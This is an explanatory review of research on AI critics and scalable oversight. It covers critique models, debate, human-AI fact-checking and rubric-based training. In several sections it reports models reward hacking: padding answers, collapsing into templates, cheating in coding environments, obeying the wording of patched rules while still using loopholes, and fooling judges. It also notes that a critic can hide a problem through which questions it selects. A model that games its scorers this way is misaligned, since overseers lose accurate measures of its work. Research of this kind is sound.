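Catching more bugs had a cost. Longer critiques were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain *hallucinated* bugs, meaning invented ones, and *nitpicks*, meaning complaints too small to matter. OpenAI made this trade-off adjustable. CriticGPT wrote many candidate critiques for each piece of code, and a program chose the one with the highest total:

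total = reward model's rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which catch more real problems but also invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus size would be best for training an AI model.

Human reviewers eased the trade-off between thoroughness and invented bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique helped mainly by deleting bad comments, and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

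OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed incorrect critiques.

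These experiments measured the quality of critiques. They did not test the eventual goal, which was for ChatGPT to write better code after training on critique-assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics might remove some human biases from the ratings and introduce new ones.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 answers, of which 50 have a serious flaw. A critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones.

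| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40, or about 30%, are right. The critic rarely flags a sound answer, but sound answers are so common that its false alarms outnumber its true ones. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were flawed, the same critic would raise 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, and 89% of its flags would be right. CriticGPT's two main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they can't show how often its flags would be right when most of the code is sound.

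Whether such a critic is useful depends on what the judge does with the flags:

| Judge's approach | Flawed answers approved | Sound answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reject every flagged answer | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Check each flag, with 90% accuracy | 14 | 9.5 | 23.5 |
| Check each flag, with 60% accuracy | 26 | 38 | 64 |

A judge who trusts the critic without checking makes twice as many mistakes as one who approves everything. To do better than approving everything, the judge must be right about more than 70% of the critic's flags.

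If approving a flawed answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, even trusting the critic blindly is better than approving everything. For a program that controls medical equipment, the ratio would be far higher than 2.4.

The critic also saves time. If each check takes ten minutes, a judge needs about 23 hours to check the 135 flagged answers, compared with 167 hours to check all 1,000. But this helps only if the judge can tell true alarms from false ones, and the newer experiments cast doubt on whether judges can.

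### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment on scalable oversight, people who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult multiple-choice questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a disappointing explanation: participants may have answered the questions they already knew and copied the model on the rest.

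This strategy can beat the model without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

Together, the person and the model score nine points higher than the model alone, even though the person catches no errors on unfamiliar questions. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points.

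Recchia and colleagues analysed 399 cases from the factual-knowledge test. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Participants who didn't chat with the model did best. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard questions would produce both longer chats and more wrong answers. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, which participants could rarely answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories.

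Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right. People who chatted with it got 69%, significantly less. People who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

People had more time in the main experiment. Each of 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. Experts had verified the correct answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, with a warning that the model was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

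The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them got 73% right, and those who didn't got 74%. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without research would have scored 75%.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but it didn't produce the doubt an overseer needs. Several participants said they had concluded the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

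Weak suggestions may be part of the reason, and a better critic might have produced a better result. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Recchia and colleagues say that their results show little about scalable oversight in general, because they tested simple methods on two-choice questions with people who were not experts. They did not test longer debates, for example. The result is still fairly informative about the method they did test. The spread of scores implies that the suggestions could have raised accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and may have lowered it by about three.

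### Show the evidence, hide the verdict

The form of the help can matter as much as its quality. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people at home check facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They scored everyone against labels from high-quality human raters.

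On 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI reported the lowest confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore gave only those 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

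They then ran ten experiments on the difficult sentences, one without help and nine with different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear effect |
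| Verdict only | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The full explanation was the most persuasive. It raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. People who saw only search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusions, and their accuracy on the difficult sentences was 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

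That improvement was the only statistically significant one among the nine kinds of help (p = .023). With nine comparisons, chance alone can produce a result this strong up to about one time in five. The finding would be more convincing if another study found the same thing.

Jain and colleagues ran a larger follow-up in which people saw the evidence. When they combined the participants' majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

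Practice seemed to matter in a later round. People without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. Quoted evidence no longer helped people, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. An organisation that tests a critic on new staff could therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

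### Little gain across a wider range of tasks

One of that project's leaders also led a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), which tested whether people and AI together could outperform AI alone on other kinds of work. The study used 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering science, facts, long documents and the detection of deception by AI systems. More than 420 people answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, and the responses were graded against the tests' published answers.

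The best combination of human and AI answers was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four questions out of 952. The researchers say their study had almost no chance of detecting an effect so small.

There wasn't much room for improvement. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. No such rule was available, because the AI was often confident when it was wrong. On the deception tests, its confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right.

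Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17 points. Their five-point improvement on questions it had answered wrongly could be due to chance. The help mostly taught people the AI's answers, which an overseer could have got directly from the AI.

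The other kind of help divided a question into smaller parts and gave people the parts on which the AI was unsure. This worked well for long documents but very badly for detecting deception, where accuracy fell to zero. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A critic that chooses which questions the judge considers can hide a problem without making a false statement.

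The participants were members of the public, so experts might have added more. Lay people did about as well as the AI on one deception test (83.3% compared with 81.7%). They tended to recognise manipulation of the kind found in everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

### Critics on both sides

A judge with one critic hears only one side. In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and each can criticise the other's case. The short debates that Jain and colleagues tested had no effect, but a late-2026 experiment with longer debates was more successful.

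In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. People chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and then chose again.

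In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. In a comparison group, people heard from a single AI adviser that argued for a true or a false statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is some of the best evidence that AI arguments can correct mistaken beliefs.

The size of the benefit is less certain. With two choices, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so a group that starts at 41.3% would gain almost nine points on average by guessing the second time. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, too few to show that their final accuracy was better than guessing. Their final accuracy was also only nine points higher than the comparison group's, a gap that chance could easily produce.

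Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote produced a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. A developer replacing human judges with a cheaper model can't assume the model will benefit from debates that help people.

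### Critics without a human judge

No person judges the work in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, where a stronger model revises its answers after reading a weaker model's critiques. Its accuracy rose on all three kinds of test:

| Test | Stronger model alone | After a weaker model's critique |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
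| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The mathematics test had only 60 problems, so the gain there amounted to two. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* also has no comparison in which the stronger model revised its answer without a critique, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. When Saunders and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, critiques improved revisions only if the model first chose the best of several critiques.

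The content of a critique did matter on the science questions. Given 16 attempts, the stronger model answered 83.8% of questions correctly at least once without critiques and 90.4% with them. When the researchers reused critiques that had led the model to abandon a correct answer, the figure was 83.3%, so the benefit disappeared.

The researchers then trained the stronger model to answer as if it had received a useful critique, meaning one that led to a correct revised answer. Its accuracy on new science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training and fell back to 39.3% after ten. The weaker model didn't need the correct answers, but they were needed to identify the useful critiques, so this training would not be possible for work that nobody can mark.

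Another approach is to critique the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether a critique is easier to judge than the work itself. Several people answered a multiple-choice exam question. Another person compared two of the answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Someone else then did the same with two critiques.

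On Chinese high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% after a critique and 91% after a critique of critiques. But the last person could draw on the work of four others. A majority vote among five people working independently takes about the same total effort and reached 82%, so the fair estimate of the benefit is nine points, not 25. The benefit was five points on an English reading test and only two on a civil service exam. Each test had 64 questions, so two points is about one or two questions.

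The method was less reliable when people judged AI models' answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone got 44% right and the larger of two models got 63%. People who read that model's answers got 69%, and those who also read its critiques got 70%. Adding another layer of critiques reduced accuracy to 66%.

In Wen and colleagues' study, AI models that criticised their own critiques mostly failed to improve, because they could choose between two different answers but could seldom correct a mistake that both shared. When both original answers were wrong, one model found the right answer only 1% of the time, compared with 98% when both were right. Asking the same model for more critiques may therefore leave its most consistent errors uncorrected.

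### Which tasks had checkable answers?

Almost all these results depend on somebody knowing the right answer:

| Experiment | Task | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Misleading summaries | Flaw that the writer had hidden |
| McAleese and colleagues | Computer code | Bug that a contractor had planted or already caught |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, surgery and Lojban | Answers verified by experts |
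| Jain and colleagues | Factual sentences | Labels from high-quality raters |
| Xu and colleagues | Nine existing tests | Published answers |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | Pairs of true and false statements |
| *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* | Science, mathematics and instructions | Answer keys and checkable instructions |
| Wen and colleagues | School and civil service exams | Answer keys |

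Checking a judge's verdict against an answer key doesn't test whether the critic found the actual flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions in which experts marked the specific errors. On medical questions, the best AI model did very well at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but its description of the error matched the experts' only 80% of the time. The hardest cases were arguments about code that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them and human experts in only 26%, so even experts may disagree about some of these flaws.

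Essays have no answer key. An essay can contain checkable errors, such as a misspelling or a false date, but people can reasonably disagree about whether its argument deserves a 3 or a 4. The ratings of ordinary summaries in OpenAI's 2022 experiment have the same problem, which is why the experiment needed the hidden flaws.

*EduPanel* (2026) used a similar method for teaching videos. Twelve experts scored the videos without help, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own. To test whether the experts would notice errors, the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points without telling them. The average of the experts' initial scores served as the standard. This design can show whether people catch large, deliberate errors, but if the experts share a mistaken idea of good teaching, the standard includes that mistake.

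Peer review of research papers is even closer to essay marking. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people received the same AI critique of a paper submitted to a conference. The AI found no faults in its own critique. The four people rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the four readers' attention to the points that mattered, or it may have led them to overlook the same things. With one paper and four readers, their closer agreement could also be chance.

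## Which lessons carry over to AI critics, and which do not?

A student might revise an essay five times to raise a machine's score, while an AI model in training goes through hundreds of rounds of grading and adjustment. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to each question and a scorer grades them. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

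Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use *rubric-based* rewards. A language model checks each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether medical advice mentions side effects, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it marks as met. An essay scorer with a rubric works in much the same way, so rubric-based training is a good place to test whether the essay findings carry over. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model's reward rises without its work getting better. It is the counterpart of gaming an essay scorer, except that the model need not intend anything.

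### Agreement before and after training

E-rater agreed with human readers much less often on essays written to fool it than on ordinary ones. An AI critic that agrees with people on ordinary answers might also fail on answers that training has shaped to score well with it. But the people who fooled e-rater knew how it worked and set out to exploit it, whereas a model in training may receive only scores.

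Optimising answers against a critic's scores can be enough to exploit its errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of expensive human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers to score well with a smaller model. That model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

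In the simplest version, a model writes *n* answers and the imitation picks its favourite. This formula fitted the results:

gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

Here *d* measures how far the selection departs from what the model would normally write, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the imitation's errors take over. With made-up values of α = 2 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

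| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.32 |

The answer that the imitation scorer scores highest among 60,000 is worse than the one it scores highest among five. A student who writes five drafts would never reach the point where quality declines, so classroom studies may understate the effect of the same kind of scorer on an AI model.

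Higher agreement on ordinary work does help. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, once with a weak scorer and once with a strong one. They compared both scorers with a panel of three leading models from different companies. On the model's answers before this training, the weak scorer agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong scorer agreed on 92% of both.

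Every 25 training steps, the panel reviewed the criteria that the scorer had just begun to mark as satisfied. With the weak scorer, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong scorer, it stayed below 30% and did not rise.

Some of the rise may be harmless, because a model probably meets the easy criteria first and leaves the doubtful ones for later. But the model trained with the weak scorer did get worse on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. It lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450, while the model trained with the strong scorer was still improving at the end. With only two scorers, the experiment can't show what level of agreement is safe, and a longer run might have exposed flaws in the strong scorer too.

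*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a scorer's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the very best answers, because training pushes a model toward those answers. A test on ordinary work contains few of them. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that a language model with a single rubric graded persuasive essays and biology answers at least as accurately as a small group of non-experts. Such a grader is useful for marking finished work, but they did not train a model against it, so it might still make a poor reward.

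### Improvement measured by the critic

In the Michigan economics course, GPT-4o, which had also suggested the comments, rated students' revisions as improved, but their quiz scores did not improve. A model's training score might overstate its progress in the same way. The overstatement would be fairly harmless if real quality kept rising alongside the score.

Training a model to score well with an AI critic can at first improve its answers by a stronger critic's standards, then make them worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31%. By step 600, the score GPT-4o-mini gave had reached 72%, while Claude's had fallen to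 about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

Claude's scores rose and then fell, whereas a critic that was too strict would have given low scores throughout. Claude might still have disliked the style that the model developed, but the late answers probably deserved their lower scores. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit.

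A scorer can also apply its rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong scorer. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.1 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

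About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the model could gain most by adding material, much as a student gains by padding an essay. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes gave credit for required information that an answer left out completely. But all these comparisons rely on AI judges, and doctors might weigh completeness against conciseness differently.

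Mathematics problems have known answers, so there is no argument about which judge is right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and train on those judgments. Zhou also stopped the model from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated.

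The gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct can't exceed the share that are wrong, since a judge can't accept more than 100%. A critic's score can therefore be most misleading on the tasks a model does worst. On a test where the model reasoned normally and got 84% right before training, the gap was only 9 points.

### Does a model learn from critiques?

Students often improve a draft without writing better the next time. The problem is more extreme when a model revises an answer within one conversation, because its weights stay the same and nothing carries over unless someone saves it. But training changes the weights directly, so weak transfer in students doesn't predict weak transfer in models.

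In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, training on critiques improved a model's answers to new questions, at least for a time. Developers can also reward this transfer directly. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method that adds the reward for the model's first answer to the rewards for its revisions, so the model can't earn the full amount by writing a poor draft and then fixing it.

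Improvements may transfer further when training is more varied. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks, with one more kept hidden from them. The best method for every fault also improved results on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

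The Brazilian students, who improved mainly at the kind of essay they had practised, are a rough parallel. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on the same study, cautions that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that further training might undo the gains.

Bad habits also transfer to new questions. Yang and colleagues graded their model on questions that were not in its training, and it still filled its answers with headings and lists. A teacher worries that a student will forget a lesson after fixing one draft, but a developer also has to worry that a model will apply a bad habit to everything it writes.

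### One critic for every answer

Tan and colleagues found that AI comments on essays were more alike than teachers' comments, but there is little evidence that this makes students' writing more alike. The effect could be stronger in AI training, where a single critic may grade everything a model writes. Some loss of variety in the model's answers would be welcome, since medical advice, for example, shouldn't vary at random.

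Yang and colleagues tracked variety with *entropy*, which is higher when a model's next word is harder to predict. In the science run, entropy averaged 0.30 between steps 300 and 600, while the independent score was falling. It averaged 0.35 with Rubric Dropout, their method, which ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Here the answers had collapsed into templates, though entropy can also fall just because a model becomes surer of good answers.

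Optimisation doesn't always cause a large loss of variety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner sorted their agents' ideas into families of methods and found that variety declined only slightly as scores improved.

A model may also learn more from a supervisor that differs from it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained stronger models on weaker models' answers. The stronger models improved more when they and the weaker models had made different mistakes.

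None of these experiments shows whether a shared critic makes different companies' models more alike. Researchers could test this by training one group of models with the same critic and another group with a different critic for each model, then comparing how much the models within each group differ from one another.

### Repairs that move the problem

After ETS added its BABEL detector, e-rater still gave higher scores for rare words, and when Pearson blocked students' templates, many of those students switched to new ones. AI developers might hope to do better, because they control the whole training process and can test a fix as often as they like.

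Length is the closest parallel between automated essay feedback and AI critics. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a correction for length in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences. Quality still fell when training went too far, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied a model that had learned to cheat in a training environment with three known exploits. When the researchers blocked two, cheating concentrated on the third. Training with a sound reward cut the cheating rate to 3%. When the researchers restored the flawed reward, the rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so the model had apparently kept some of what it had learned.

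Patching loopholes can also teach a model to look compliant. In simulated settings such as credit cards and drug patents, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) added rules to close each loophole a model found. Later outputs often followed the wording of the new rules while still using the same loophole.

Changing how the score works is more promising. The student described earlier, with a 4 for argument and a 10 for length, averages 7. If the score were the lower of the two numbers, it would be 4, and more padding would not raise it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a similar idea, grouping criteria into dimensions that an answer must satisfy together. Training with an ordinary weighted sum made medical answers cover more points but left them less appropriate than the untrained model's. Training with the grouped version made them more appropriate without reducing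 coverage.

Ignoring random criteria helped only in part. Yang and colleagues' science model still fell 16 points from its peak, instead of 22.

### What developers can do that schools can't

A computer can run code and check formal proofs, which removes much of the need for a proxy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made a test environment harder to cheat in, partly by restricting access to files. The cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and models still completed about 83% of the tasks.

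*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions during training. The developers ran the model's code in a separate environment so it couldn't interfere with the tests, and removed project history that might give away the solution. A second AI judge then checked code that had passed for cheating, and gave no reward to code where it found any.

Developers can also retrain a critic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys methods that update the critic along with the model, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed set of blind spots. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. Developers can measure what a critic misses by planting errors, as OpenAI did with bugs in code.

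Modern critics also take meaning into account, and repetition did not fool Walsh and Ivan's scorer. But training against Mahmoud and colleagues' strong scorer, which also took meaning into account, still produced bloated answers because the rubric rewarded them.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

For work that a computer can't check, a developer might use several judges, but this helps less when they make the same errors. This formula estimates how many independent judges a group is worth:

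independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges are worth three if *r* is 0 but only one if *r* is 1. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that chose the better of two answers:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
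|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, but a unanimous verdict from them provides little more evidence than one model's verdict. The mixed group provides more independent evidence but is less accurate, so variety alone isn't enough.

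Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good judges will all seem wrong on the items where the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues added errors to the key and found little effect on the results for small models. The effect could be larger for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

Other studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between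 language models and a different kind of automated judge.

Training can make this worse. In Zhou's experiment, wrong answers that fooled the model's own judge also fooled judges not used in the training. A panel of models from three families, which had to approve an answer unanimously, accepted 44% of wrong answers before the training and 55% afterwards.

### When the writer is as capable as the judge

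AI judges do best when, like most teachers, they are more capable than the writer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models improved their answers using feedback from users, and judges had to recognise the better version. A much stronger judge recognised a small model's improvements 81% of the time, compared with 68% for the small model itself. When the writer was nearly as capable as the judge, the judge was right only 55% of the time.

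An AI judge can also hold back a better model. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge whose own answer is wrong marks the right one as a mistake. A judge that gets 70% of the answers right would give a perfect model a score of 70%. Training on those scores would reward the model for matching the judge's errors.

More reassuringly, Gao and colleagues found that a writing model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. Both were small by current standards, so this may not hold for a writing model that is far more capable than the model judging it.

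Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, apply these worries to AI systems that do safety research. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deciding whether a new AI system is safe involves tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a good result on an honesty test reveals about behaviour in real use.
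2. Training a research system on human approval rewards whatever reviewers approve, including their mistakes.
3. The errors that survive are therefore the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.
4. Other sciences correct such errors through repeated trials, but an unsafe system could do serious damage before anyone discovers the mistake.

Researchers could therefore end up with a convincing but false safety assessment, even if no AI system was trying to deceive them.

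Bowkis and colleagues add that correct pieces of research can still combine into a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%.

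Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has these problems too, but they expect AI to make them worse through stronger optimisation, unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and more closely correlated errors. The experiments on training and on shared mistakes support the concerns about optimisation and correlated errors, but mostly on tasks where researchers had an answer key or a stronger judge. Bowkis and colleagues' paper presents an argument without an experiment, so it gives no estimate of how often reviewers would approve faulty safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately chose faults that benchmarks can measure, so the harder tasks remain untested.

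### Four tests for an AI critic

Developers can score a model with a judge it never trained against, as several of these experiments did, and the result can change which model looks best. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), the standard training method got a higher training score than a new method (0.564 versus 0.549), but an independent judge scored the new method higher (0.317 versus 0.271).

The independent judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues tried a cheaper measure that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This measure stopped improving at roughly the same point as the panel's scores.

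If developers keep using an independent judge to choose between models, they end up optimizing for its scores too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore used their unseen benchmark to choose a method, then tested that method with a separate audit. Since AI judges share blind spots, some of the final checks should use people or answer keys.

Judges can also record their own answer before they see anyone else's. Zhou tested this with an AI judge. When the judge saw a proposed answer and was told to recompute it, it accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself, and the method would help much less on problems it couldn't solve.

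The test remains incomplete with human judges. Some critique experiments asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's arguments, but none described here randomly varied that order. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* proposes, as a further safeguard for research papers, that whoever writes a critique should not be able to turn it into a verdict alone.

A third test is to count missed flaws as well as false alarms. OpenAI counted both for CriticGPT. Developers should repeat the count after training, because one rate can change without the other. Zhou's figures for the model as its own judge imply the following:

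| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected (false alarms) | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong answers accepted (missed flaws) | 65% | 91% |

A developer who counted only false alarms would have concluded that the judge was as good as ever.

Finally, developers can track diversity. Yang and colleagues recorded entropy during training, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner recorded how varied their agents' ideas were, but neither group tested whether a drop could serve as a warning. As with essays, the fairest comparison of diversity would be among answers that an independent judge rates equally good.
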